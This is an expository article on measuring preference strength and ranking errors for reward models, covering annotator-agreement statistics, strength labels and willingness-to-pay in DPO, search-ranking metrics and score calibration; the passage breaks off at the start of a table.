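Chance agreement is how often the annotators would match if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, so the two careless annotators get 0. The correction can be large. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) had language models judge pairs of responses. They agreed 78% of the time on average, but their Fleiss's kappa, a version that allows more than two judges, was only 0.39. Putting both averages into the formula implies they would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance.

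Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally. That suits unordered categories, but two annotators who say "much better" and "slightly better" of the same response are closer than two who prefer different responses. Weighted kappa therefore penalises disagreements by size, usually by the square of the gap between the labels. Krippendorff's alpha lets the tester choose the distance:

α = 1 − (average distance between labels for the same item) / (average distance between labels drawn at random from all items)

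The nominal distance is 1 for any two different labels. The interval distance is the squared difference between the labels' numbers. The ordinal distance depends only on the labels' order. It is the square of roughly how many collected labels lie between the two.

The choice can reverse which of two teams appears more reliable. In this invented example, two teams of two annotators each label ten pairs of responses. Labels of 2 and 1 mean that the first response is much better or slightly better, and −2 and −1 mean the same for the second response. Team 1's annotators always agree on which response is better but disagree on how much better for six pairs. Team 2's annotators give identical labels to six pairs and prefer opposite responses in the other four. In three of those four, each annotator labels their preferred response much better. Each team uses all four labels equally often.

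| Measure | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical labels | 40% | 60% |
| Same response preferred | 100% | 60% |
| Alpha, nominal distance | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Alpha, ordinal distance | 0.77 | −0.06 |
| Alpha, interval distance | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Team 2 is twice as reliable as Team 1 by the nominal distance. By the other two distances, Team 1 does well and Team 2 does no better than chance. Team 1 is the better choice for a developer who wants preference labels. But its score of 0.89 depends on the assumption that "much better" is exactly twice as strong as "slightly better", which the calculation doesn't test.

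### Correlation without agreement

Correlation is a poor substitute for these measures because it ignores constant offsets. If one annotator scores every answer 0.3 points lower than another annotator does, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never match.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, used a two-step test to address this problem. They had 54 language models grade 1,994 answers against reference answers, and three people graded each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. Of the 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human grade. They then grouped each model with the three annotators and calculated kappa for every pair of graders. A model passed if its average kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the human average, and 27 did. GPT-4o, for example, had a correlation of 0.82 but failed because its average kappa was 0.73, compared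 with 0.80 for the human annotators.

The principle is sound, but these results support it less strongly than the drop from 36 to 27 models suggests. Every model that passed the kappa test had a correlation of at least 0.826, and the nine that failed had 0.823 or less, so a correlation threshold of 0.825 would have picked the same 27 models.

A constant offset in a reward model's scores is harmless because their zero point is arbitrary. Offsets and differences of scale do more harm in the labels used to train the model. If one annotator's "much better" is another's "slightly better", pooling their labels mixes two scales.

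### Ways of asking for strength

The oldest method is to have annotators rate each response separately, for instance from 1 to 7, and subtract one rating from the other. Whitfill and Slocum object that such scales have no fixed unit, since a response rated 1 out of 5 is not one fifth as good as one rated 5.

Other projects ask for a strength label with each comparison. In 2023, Meta's annotators for Llama 2 chose among four degrees, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset chose "slightly better", "better" or "much better". These labels are coded as 1, 2 and 3, with a minus sign if the annotator preferred the first response.

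Developers can use these labels in training by subtracting a margin m from the lead of the chosen response:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

A margin of 3 raises the loss at a lead of 3 from 0.05 to 0.69, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) sets the margin to the label's number by default. This is convenient, but it treats the step from "slightly better" to "better" as equal to the step from "better" to "much better", which the annotators did not say.

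A slider avoids the coarse categories. Wilde and colleagues used one in 2021 to teach robots. People moved it towards whichever of two trajectories they preferred, and moved it further if the preference was stronger. But the end of the slider still has no fixed meaning, so one person may move it halfway to express the same strength of preference that another expresses by moving it all the way.

Willingness to pay measures strength of preference in units of money. The annotator states the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five dollars is five times one dollar on any prompt, so in principle the answers can be added up across prompts.

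### Agreement on strength labels

Published agreement figures for strength labels range from poor to excellent. All of these are kappas with quadratic weights:

| Dataset | Source of the strength labels | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Comparisons by four annotators | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | Differences between separate ratings | 0.39 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Comparisons, after filtering | 0.88 |
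| HelpSteer3-Preference | Comparisons, after filtering | 0.89 |

The two low figures come from *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why annotators disagree, and the two high ones from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Much of the gap is probably due to filtering. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three spanned more than 2 points. If five annotators answer 3, 2, 2, −1 and −2, the dataset keeps 3, 2 and 2 and discards the labels from the two people who preferred the other response. A kappa of 0.89 therefore measures agreement among the labels that were kept, not how closely a new annotator would match them. The HelpSteer2 figure is also lowered by noise, because subtracting one noisy rating from another adds up the noise in both.

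Filtering can also distort later research on the same data. Khorasani and colleagues asked whether stronger labels in HelpSteer3-Preference are more reliable. They hid one annotator's label and kept the cases in which the remaining annotators preferred the same response. The hidden annotator agreed with them in 96% of cases when their labels averaged 1.5 or less in strength, and in 100% when they averaged more. But the filter alone guarantees the 100%. If two labels on the same side average more than 1.5, at least one has a strength of 2 or more. A label for the other response would be at least 3 points away from it, and Wang and colleagues had already removed every such pair.

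Asking the same people twice is a cleaner test. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 cases they had first called "much better" (74%) and in 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better" (59%). Stronger preferences were repeated more often, but with so few cases, a gap this large would turn up about one time in six even if strength made no difference. Because of the gap, the researchers used only the "much better" pairs for their reward model, which left 291 of 673 clear preferences. They did not check whether people gave the same strength the second time.

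Annotators' habits may also vary by employer. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the labels for general, science and coding prompts cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while those for multilingual prompts cluster around a tie. One company supplied the annotators for the first three groups, and another supplied those for the multilingual prompts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first company trained its staff, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier and the responses closer in quality. In either case, a reward model trained with margins would learn larger gaps for coding than for Chinese or Korean.

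### When ratings and comparisons conflict

If people had a stable sense of how much they prefer one response to another, ratings and direct comparisons should at least favor the same response. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Some annotators rated each response from 1 to 7, while others compared the two directly. Both methods allowed ties.

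| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result from both methods | 40.6% |
| Ratings tie, comparison picks a winner | 27.5% |
| Comparison ties, ratings pick a winner | 17.5% |
| Each method picks a different winner | 14.2% |

The paper mainly reports that the methods disagreed about 60% of the time, but in most of those cases one method gave a tie and the other a winner. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time. Different people did the two tasks, 13 for each, so some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people. One annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting a tie on one side as half a match.

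Whether people compare responses or rate them separately seems to change what they look for. In one case that Bansal and colleagues examined, annotators who compared the two responses chose the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. Even when annotators scored both responses side by side, the preferences implied by their scores differed from those implied by separate ratings on 58% of pairs.

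The conflict also appeared in evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. They measured how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate against a stronger model.

| How people judged the result | Gain with comparison-trained reward model | Gain with rating-trained reward model |
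|---|---|---|
| By comparison | 11.2 points | 5.3 points |
| By rating | 4.3 points | 5.0 points |

Training on comparisons looks twice as good as training on ratings when the results are judged by comparison, but the two look about equal when judged by rating. A developer who trains and tests with the same method may therefore overestimate the benefit.

### The case for comparisons

Shah and colleagues made the standard argument for comparisons in *When Is It Better to Compare Than to Score?* (2014). In experiments with online workers, they found that comparisons were usually faster than numerical scores and less noisy per answer. But a comparison carries less information than a score, so the better choice depends on how noisy each method is for the task.

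In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 art experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement among the experts, measured by Kendall's W (0 for unrelated rankings, 1 for identical ones), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons had an advantage because each expert made about 24 per painting but gave only one rating. However, control experiments that gave both methods the same number of judgments still favoured comparisons.

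This advantage is in ordering, but Zhao and colleagues found that ratings helped measure distances. They turned the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 with two statistical methods, and the two sets of scores differed by 0.28 points on average. When they anchored both methods to the ratings of the paintings the experts most agreed on, the difference fell to 0.16.

Comparisons can be unreliable too. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), 20 graduate students who compared answers to difficult questions were often inconsistent, for example preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that an assertive, long-winded or flattering style swayed language-model judges more when they compared responses than when they scored them separately. The judges also tended not to call a tie when two responses were equally good. People may not judge this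 way, but many preference datasets now use language models as annotators.

### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum proved that comparisons of single responses can't always identify the best model, and they propose using willingness to pay as the remedy. They hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience, and collected more than 25,000 judgments on responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The labellers ranked two responses and entered the most they would pay to get the better one. In some versions of the task, they instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Ranking the responses and entering an amount reportedly took 6–10% longer than ranking alone.

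The extreme values make sense. One labeller put a value of 6.34 on replacing a response that was only a spreadsheet error with a full answer about data structures. A slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13 more than an adequate one.

To use the payments, Whitfill and Slocum changed the loss in DPO. A policy trained with DPO has an implicit reward for each response, β × log(p/q), where p and q are the response's probabilities under the trained and starting policies. Ordinary DPO puts the implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss. The payment version, cardinal DPO, makes the gap between them match the stated amount:

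loss = (reward of better response − reward of worse response − payment)²

Cardinal DPO predicted payments on held-out pairs with 56% lower squared error than ordinary DPO. Whitfill and Slocum take this as a sign that payments contain information that choices lack. This is only weak evidence, because cardinal DPO is trained to reduce this error and ordinary DPO is not trained on payments. A model that predicted the average payment for every pair might also have had a lower error than ordinary DPO.

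They also argue that the payments refute the Bradley–Terry model, because their distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. But the model only requires the noise in each choice to be logistic. Reward gaps can vary in any way from pair to pair, depending on which responses are in the dataset.

### Three experiments with payments

The most direct experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which model they preferred overall. The labeller also gave a choice and a payment for each prompt. Training adjusted only the relative weight of the two models in a mixture. In this setup, ordinary DPO in effect counts the prompts on which each model was preferred, while cardinal DPO adds up the payments.

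| Method | Favoured the preferred model (401 cases) | When the methods disagreed (48 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal DPO | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 83.3% | 33.3% |

The percentages for the 48 cases add up to more than 100 because both methods count as right when the labeller had no preference between the models. The sum of the stated payments predicted the labeller's separate overall verdict better than a count of wins did, although counting wins was already right in five cases out of six. This is the best evidence that stated payments are informative, but the same labeller gave both the payments and the verdict, and may have tried to keep them consistent. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

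The second experiment replaced people with a reward model that served as the ground truth. Ordinary DPO learned only which response scored higher, while cardinal DPO learned the exact difference. Cardinal DPO raised the policy's average ground-truth reward above the starting model's by 50% more than ordinary DPO did, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large differences. No human labeller could supply differences this exact, so the result shows how much perfect strength labels would help.

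The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real payments. Whitfill and Slocum measured how often each policy's implicit reward ranked held-out pairs correctly, and then weighted each pair by its payment. They repeated this for three values of β:

| β | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, cardinal | Payment-weighted, ordinary | Payment-weighted, cardinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
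| 0.1 (main result) | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

In the main result, the two methods are almost equal on plain accuracy, but cardinal DPO is about 4 points better when serious mistakes count for more. It gave up small improvements to gain large ones. On pairs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged to differ mainly in substance, cardinal DPO led 47.2% to 44.8%, and on pairs that differed mainly in style, it trailed 55.6% to 66.7%.

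Cardinal DPO led on payment-weighted accuracy at every β, which is encouraging. But in the main result, neither method did much better than the 50% expected from chance, and both did far worse at the highest β. A 4-point difference is hard to trust when results vary this much and have no margins of error. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, cardinal DPO won 5.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 and ordinary DPO won 3.8%, so both models were weak.

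### Objections to payments

Nobody in these experiments paid real money, so people may have named amounts they would never pay. Whitfill and Slocum rely on earlier economic research which, in their reading, found no major difference between stated and real payments. Exaggerating every amount by the same factor wouldn't change how policies rank, but uneven exaggeration could, for example if labellers overstate what they would pay to avoid medical errors because that seems the responsible answer.

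Wealth is a harder problem, because a dollar means less to a rich labeller, who will name larger amounts for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes differences in wealth and in how labellers use the scale, but also real differences in importance. Each item in their training data had only one labeller, so if one labeller got medical questions and another got trivia, the division would make a typical medical error count for no more than a typical trivia error. Assigning items at random would largely prevent this, but it would not settle how to weigh a person who cares a great deal about the responses against one who hardly cares. Whitfill and Slocum avoid that question by treating the labels as estimates of one developer's preferences.

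Most developers have avoided numerical labels because of concerns about noise. Whitfill and Slocum found agreement of about 67% on a small set of items that several labellers judged, somewhat below the 73% among InstructGPT's contractors. They don't report how closely the labellers' amounts matched, or whether a labeller would name a similar amount a week later.

How precise payments need to be depends on the trade-off. In the earlier example, avoiding a medical error was worth 100 and tidier spelling 0.2. A labeller who misjudged each value by a factor of three in either direction would still value avoiding the error at least 55 times as highly as tidier spelling, whereas perfectly consistent choices would record one win for each. When two improvements have similar value, errors that large would hide the difference between them, and a simple choice would probably work as well.

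## What has research on search rankings learned about costly errors?

Search engineers dealt with the problem that some ranking errors matter more than others long before reward models existed. A useless page in first place hurts users more than one in fortieth place. In the field of learning to rank, researchers train a model to score documents for a query, and the search engine sorts the documents by score. The query corresponds to a prompt and the documents to candidate responses.

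Search datasets usually have a grade for every document, and most preference datasets lack such grades. The public dataset Web30K has about 31,500 queries with an average of 119 documents each, graded from 0 to 4. Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2022) report in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* that 51.4% of the documents have a grade of 0 and only 0.8% have a grade of 4.

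### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise training

A pointwise loss compares each document's score with its own label. If the labels are just relevant or irrelevant, the usual choice is the logistic loss, which treats σ(score) as the probability that the document is relevant.

A pairwise loss compares the scores of two documents for the same query. The best-known one, RankNet, is −log σ(s₁ − s₂), where document 1 has the higher label. This is the same formula as the Bradley–Terry loss for reward models.

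A listwise loss covers all the documents for a query at once. The softmax loss turns the scores into shares, exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), and pushes each document's share towards its share of the total label, so two documents with labels of 3 and 1 should get 75% and 25%. Pairwise and listwise training usually produce better rankings than pointwise training, but both use only the differences between scores.

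### Discounted cumulative gain

Kalervo Järvelin and Jaana Kekäläinen introduced the standard measure of ranking quality, discounted cumulative gain (DCG), in 2002. Bai and colleagues use a common version:

DCG = sum over documents of (2^label − 1) / log₂(rank + 1)

The numerator is the document's gain, which is 0, 1, 3, 7 or 15 for labels 0 to 4. Dividing by the logarithm discounts documents further down the ranking, so the first document counts in full, the second at 63% and the fifth at 39%. Normalised DCG (NDCG) divides the result by the DCG of the ideal order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. NDCG@10 counts only the first ten places.

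Suppose five documents, P, Q, R, S and T, have labels of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. One ranking swaps the top two and another swaps the bottom two.

| Order | Kendall's tau | DCG | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R, S, T (ideal) | 1 | 21.35 | 1 |
| Q, P, R, S, T | 0.8 | 18.39 | 0.862 |
| P, Q, R, T, S | 0.8 | 21.30 | 0.998 |

Kendall's tau is the same for both swaps, but the swap at the top lowers DCG 67 times as much. Two separate weights produce this difference:

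loss from a swap = difference in gain × difference in discount factor

Swapping P and Q gives a loss of 8 × 0.369 = 2.95, while swapping S and T gives 1 × 0.044 = 0.04. Value and position each make the first loss about eight times larger. The value weight reflects how much better one document is than the other, and the position weight reflects how likely users are to look at each place in the list. If P and Q had the same label, swapping them would cause no loss, even at the top of the list.

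The value weight depends on the formula for gain, which is a convention. With the label itself as the gain, swapping the top two documents gives an NDCG of 0.950, while swapping Q and T, which puts a useless document second, gives 0.900. With the usual exponential gains, the order reverses, and the first swap scores 0.862 and the second 0.920. The grades alone can't settle which formula is right, because they don't measure how much more a 4 is worth than a 3.

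Normalising also discards differences between queries. If one query has documents labelled 4 and 0 and another has documents labelled 1 and 0, putting the wrong document first gives an NDCG of 0.63 for both, but it lowers DCG by 5.5 on the first query and by 0.4 on the second. NDCG in effect rescales each query by its own factor, which can change which policy looks best, by Whitfill and Slocum's theorem.

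### Rank correlations that weight errors

NDCG requires a label for every document. For cases where there are only two rankings to compare, researchers have developed several correlations that penalise some errors more than others.

Emine Yilmaz, Javed Aslam and Stephen Robertson introduced average precision (AP) correlation in 2008. For each document below first place in the ranking under test, the tester finds the share of documents above it that belong above it:

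AP correlation = 2/(n − 1) × (sum over ranks i from 2 to n of C(i)/(i − 1)) − 1

C(i) is the number of documents correctly placed above the one at rank i. A wrongly ordered pair lowers the score more the closer its lower document is to the top of the ranking, regardless of how valuable the two documents are. Vigna shows that this measure is a form of Kendall's tau in which each pair is weighted by 1/(i − 1), where i is the rank of the lower document.

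Rank-biased overlap (RBO), which William Webber, Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel proposed in 2010, compares the top of two lists at every depth:

RBO = (1 − p) × sum over depths d of p^(d − 1) × (documents shared by both top-d lists)/d

The number p is the probability that a reader who has looked at one result goes on to the next. At p = 0.9, the average reader looks at ten results. The lists may differ in length and in the documents they contain. RBO ranges from 0 to 1. It isn't a correlation, because reversing a list doesn't give the lowest possible value.

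Vigna's own weighted tau gives each pair a weight of 1/rank for one document plus 1/rank for the other:

weighted tau = (weight of concordant pairs − weight of discordant pairs) / weight of all pairs

This version of the formula assumes there are no ties. The full version handles them, which AP correlation doesn't. If neither list is the ground truth, the tester calculates the result once with each list's ranks and averages the two. The weights are added because multiplying them would barely penalize a swap between the first and last documents.

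The table shows these measures for the two swaps and for two larger errors. One puts the worst document, T, first, and the other puts the best document, P, last. The remaining documents stay in order.

| Measure | Top two swapped | Bottom two swapped | Worst put first | Best put last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AP correlation | 0.50 | 0.88 | −0.04 | 0.50 |
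| RBO (p = 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Vigna's weighted tau | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| NDCG | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Label of first document | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

All the weighted measures penalise the swap at the top more. But RBO and Vigna's weighted tau score the two larger errors identically, because they treat the two lists symmetrically, and NDCG scores them almost the same. These errors have very different effects in best-of-n, where a reward model that puts the worst response first selects it, while one that puts the best response last selects the second best.

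Ravi Kumar and Sergei Vassilvitskii proposed a more general distance in 2010, which lets the tester set the costs:

distance = sum over discordant pairs of wᵢ × wⱼ × pᵢ × pⱼ × Dᵢⱼ

Here w is a document's importance, p is the average penalty per place for moving it from its rank in one list to its rank in the other, and D is how different the two documents are. If w and p are both 1 and D is the difference in ground-truth reward, the distance is the total stake of the misordered pairs. Dividing this distance by the total stake of all pairs and subtracting the result from 1 gives stake-weighted accuracy. In the earlier example with rewards of 10, 9.9, 4, 3 and 0, stake-weighted accuracy is 0.998 if A and B are swapped and 0.89 if B and C are swapped, while ordinary accuracy is 0.9 in both cases.

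Henzgen and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Weighting by Tying*, also let the tester choose the weights, but attach them to the gaps between neighbouring ranks. A gap of 0 makes two ranks equivalent and a gap of 1 makes them fully distinct. The penalty for reversing two items grows with the total gap between their ranks, up to a maximum of 1. The tester can use these weights to emphasise both ends of a list, which would suit someone who wants to find excellent responses and avoid terrible ones.

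### How much the choice of weights matters

Vigna tested the weighted tau on a network of about four million Wikipedia pages, ranked by several measures of how central each page is. The closeness measure gives very high scores to nearly isolated pages, so its top 20 were obscure places and lists of politicians. The United States ranked first under both harmonic centrality, which avoids this problem, and PageRank.

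| Pair of rankings | Kendall's tau | Vigna's weighted tau |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic centrality and closeness | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Harmonic centrality and PageRank | 0.61 | 0.92 |

Millions of minor pages dominate Kendall's tau, so it does not reflect the disagreement at the top. The weighted version matches what a reader sees in the top 20, although it also gives a suspiciously high correlation of 0.65 between closeness and PageRank. The result depends on how quickly the weights fall with rank. Weights that fall logarithmically gave almost the same figures as Kendall's tau, while weights that fall with the square of the rank made all the sensible rankings nearly indistinguishable. Vigna chose between the weighting schemes partly by inspecting the top pages and acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal.

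Some weighted correlations also don't average zero for random rankings. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (Lombardo, 2025) studies versions that give an item a large weight if it is near the top of either list. In a random ranking, an item near the top of one list is usually far from the top of the other, so the items with the most weight tend to be ranked very differently in the two lists. For a random order of films, a weighted Kendall correlation was −0.28, or −0.53 with steeper weights. Vigna's version avoids this problem when there are no ties, because it takes its weights from one list at a time and a random order is equally likely to get each pair right or wrong.

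To correct this, Lombardo applies an increasing function to the correlation. The function leaves −1 and 1 unchanged and makes the average for random rankings zero. Lombardo fits it by calculating the correlation for every possible order of lists of up to ten items, and for random samples of orders for longer lists. The correction changed the two random results above to 0.001 and 0.015.

Ordinary correlations can miss ranking errors. Lombardo describes an example with more than 1,300 films in which the last film is moved to first place. Spearman's correlation is still 0.996 and Kendall's 0.997, while the standardised weighted Kendall correlations are 0.76 and 0.77. However, the listed ranks show the best film in last place, not the worst film in first. Both errors give the same correlations, so neither weighting nor standardising reveals which one occurred.

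### Why advertisers need more than an order

Advertising systems use scores in calculations as well as for sorting. The expected revenue from showing an ad is the advertiser's bid per click multiplied by the probability of a click. Suppose one ad has a bid of $1 and a 4% chance of a click, and another has a bid of $3 and a 1% chance. The first is worth 4 cents and the second 3 cents. If a model predicts 4% and 2%, it still ranks the click probabilities correctly, but the second ad's estimated revenue rises to 6 cents, so the system chooses the less valuable ad.

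Yan, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models*, call a model scale-calibrated if an increasing function converts its scores into the expected labels. They prove that losses based only on score differences don't ensure this, because adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. In continued training, the average score may also drift towards positive or negative infinity until rounding errors obscure the differences between documents' scores.

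They tried three remedies, each of which anchors the scores during training:

- Adding a pointwise loss to the ranking loss.
- Giving the network two outputs, one trained with each loss, and using only the pointwise output afterwards.
- Adding an imaginary document with a fixed score of 0 and an adjustable label to every list, so that the real documents' scores have something to be measured against.

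They compared these methods with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the finished model's scores. The table gives results for Istella, a public search dataset, both with the original grades and with labels reduced to relevant or irrelevant. Expected calibration error (ECE) is in units of the label.

| Training method | NDCG@10 (binary) | ECE (binary) | NDCG@10 (graded) | ECE (graded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
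| Pointwise loss | 0.638 | 0.018 | 0.679 | 0.054 |
| Softmax loss | 0.698 | 0.596 | 0.698 | 955 |
| Softmax, then Platt scaling | 0.698 | 0.024 | 0.698 | 0.062 |
| Softmax plus pointwise loss | 0.686 | 0.021 | 0.684 | 0.197 |
| Softmax with imaginary document | 0.698 | 0.023 | 0.699 | 0.061 |

The softmax model ranks documents well, but its scores are useless as estimates of the labels. Platt scaling corrects most of this error without changing the order of the documents, and the imaginary-document method does only slightly better. Adding a pointwise loss worked much less well with the original grades than with binary labels, and the grades more closely resemble degrees of response quality.

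The case for anchoring during training is stronger in Google's search advertising system, which trains continuously. After five months of data, the softmax model's average predicted click rate was 99.6% below that of the existing pointwise model, and its ranking quality was 1.8% worse. Platt scaling corrected the average but couldn't restore the ranking quality. Training with both the softmax and pointwise losses kept the average unchanged and improved ranking by 0.9%, and Google adopted this method.

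Bai and colleagues found that the logistic loss conflicts with the listwise softmax loss. If two documents have click probabilities of 50% and 10%, the logistic loss pushes their scores 2.2 apart, the difference in log-odds. The softmax loss pushes them 1.6 apart, the logarithm of 50/10, so no pair of scores can minimize both. Bai and colleagues resolve this by applying the listwise loss to shares of σ(score) instead of exp(score), so that both losses are lowest when σ(score) equals the true probability.

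Bai and colleagues' method improved both ranking and calibration slightly over the plain combination on three public datasets. On YouTube search, the plain combination ranked slightly better, raising NDCG@10 by 0.15% against 0.13% for their method, but it predicted clicks less accurately than the existing model. Bai and colleagues considered it unsuitable for that reason, so the choice rested on a cardinal measure. In a live test with millions of users, their method raised the click rate by 0.66%, and YouTube adopted it. However, the public tests treated every nonzero grade as equally relevant, so they don't show whether the method can distinguish good documents from excellent ones.

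Later work has questioned whether a single conversion curve is enough. *MLPlatt* (2026) notes that a ranker's scores are meaningful only relative to other scores in the same listing, and converts them to click probabilities without changing the order. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) argues that calibration should also be able to correct ranking mistakes. It lets the conversion depend on an item's features, so the order has to stay the same only among items with the same features. LinkedIn's system estimates a separate click probability for each of 25 places in the list, because people click more on results they are more likely to see. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) reports that this raised the area under the ROC curve for job-search clicks from 0.670 to 0.710.

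Microsoft's advertising team found that a model can be well calibrated on all the ads it scores but poorly calibrated on those that remain after filtering. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared ads' predicted probability of relevance with how often they were judged relevant. In two regions, the same model's ECE was 1.6% and 1.9% at its output but 7.8% and 8.1% after other filters had removed some of the ads. The remaining ads were less relevant than other ads with the same score because the filters used information that the score didn't capture.

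The team fitted a new increasing function for converting scores on the surviving ads and tested it for 20 days on 5% of searches. ECE before the auction fell to 3.1% and 2.3%. The system showed 3.1% and 9.2% fewer ads, mostly by dropping irrelevant ones, and click rates rose by 1.0% and 2.0% with no significant change in revenue. A test of how well the scores ranked the ads would have shown almost no improvement, because the function was increasing.

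### Does it make sense to average these measures?

Search researchers normally average a measure such as NDCG over many queries, but some consider this a mistake. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, defend the view that averages are meaningful only on an interval scale, where equal differences in the number represent equal differences in quality. They say that most popular measures do not have such a scale and propose moving their values to evenly spaced points.

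Reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, is the most disputed case. Falling from first place to second lowers the score by 0.5, but falling from second to tenth lowers it by only 0.4. A search engine that puts the relevant result first on one query and tenth on another therefore averages 0.55, while an engine that puts it second on both averages 0.5.

| Measure | First engine | Second engine |
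|---|---|---|
| Average reciprocal rank | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Average with evenly spaced values (1.0 for first place, 0.1 for tenth) | 0.55 | 0.90 |

In 2017, Norbert Fuhr listed averaging reciprocal rank among the field's common mistakes. Tetsuya Sakai replied that the averaging was legitimate and objected to treating such advice as absolute. Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, objects that researchers would have to discard or alter most of their established measures if they followed the interval-scale argument. In Moffat's view, a measure assigns each ranking a number for how useful it is to a user, and unevenly spaced numbers are valid if there is an outside reason for choosing them.

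Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles can be used to test whether the spacing of a metric's values is justified. Reciprocal rank gives 1 when the first relevant result is in first place, 0.5 when it is in second place and 0 when the user finds nothing. Averaging these values makes sense if the user is indifferent between a certain second place and an even chance of first place or nothing. Evenly spaced values make sense if the user is indifferent between a certain second place and an even chance of first or third, so both spacings depend on what users want. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr are right that an order alone doesn't justify the spacing of reciprocal rank, but it doesn't justify even spacing either.

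### What carries over to reward models

The findings about training apply most directly to reward models, because RankNet's loss and the Bradley–Terry loss have the same formula. A reward model's average score can drift in the same way. Anchoring the scores prevents this drift. Otherwise, it helps mainly when a developer applies the same cutoff to every prompt, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't affect best-of-n or RLHF.

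Reward models used for RLHF need to get relative distances right, and research on advertising helps less with this. Advertisers can check predicted click rates by counting clicks. Developers can likewise check predicted preferences against people's choices, but choice rates don't measure how much a choice matters. Payments of the kind that Whitfill and Slocum collected are closer to an external scale like the one advertisers have.

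Weighting results by their value requires graded labels. In Web30K, the 0.8% of documents with the top grade account for about 12% of the total gain, so NDCG gives rare, excellent documents extra influence. With one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, NDCG can only be 1 or 0.63, so its average is 0.63 + 0.37 × accuracy and adds no information beyond accuracy. Datasets with ratings of each response allow a graded NDCG, but the developer still has to decide how much each step on the rating scale is worth.

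Position weights require a model of the user. People who search pay less attention to results further down the list, and click records show how quickly their attention falls. A chatbot user usually sees only one response, so this model doesn't apply. In best-of-n, only the top-ranked response matters, which corresponds to NDCG@1. In the earlier example, NDCG@1 is 0 when the worst document comes first and 0.47 when the best comes last, whereas the full NDCG is about 0.7 for both. In RLHF, how much a response matters depends on how likely the policy is to give it, which can't be determined from its rank.

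Somani and colleagues' result suggests that a reward model calibrated on a benchmark may be poorly calibrated on the responses it later scores. A safety or length filter can change which responses reach the reward model, and RLHF changes the responses themselves.

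## Which features of a reward do selection and training methods use?

An error in a reward model's scores matters only if it affects the method that uses them. Cubing every score, for example, wouldn't change which response best-of-n picks, but it would change the policy that RLHF produces. The table shows how four kinds of change affect the main methods. It includes Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their scores, and a fixed cutoff, where a developer discards any response that scores below a set value.

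| Method | Add a constant to one prompt's scores | Multiply all scores by one positive factor | Multiply each prompt's scores by its own positive factor | Change the spacing but keep each prompt's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
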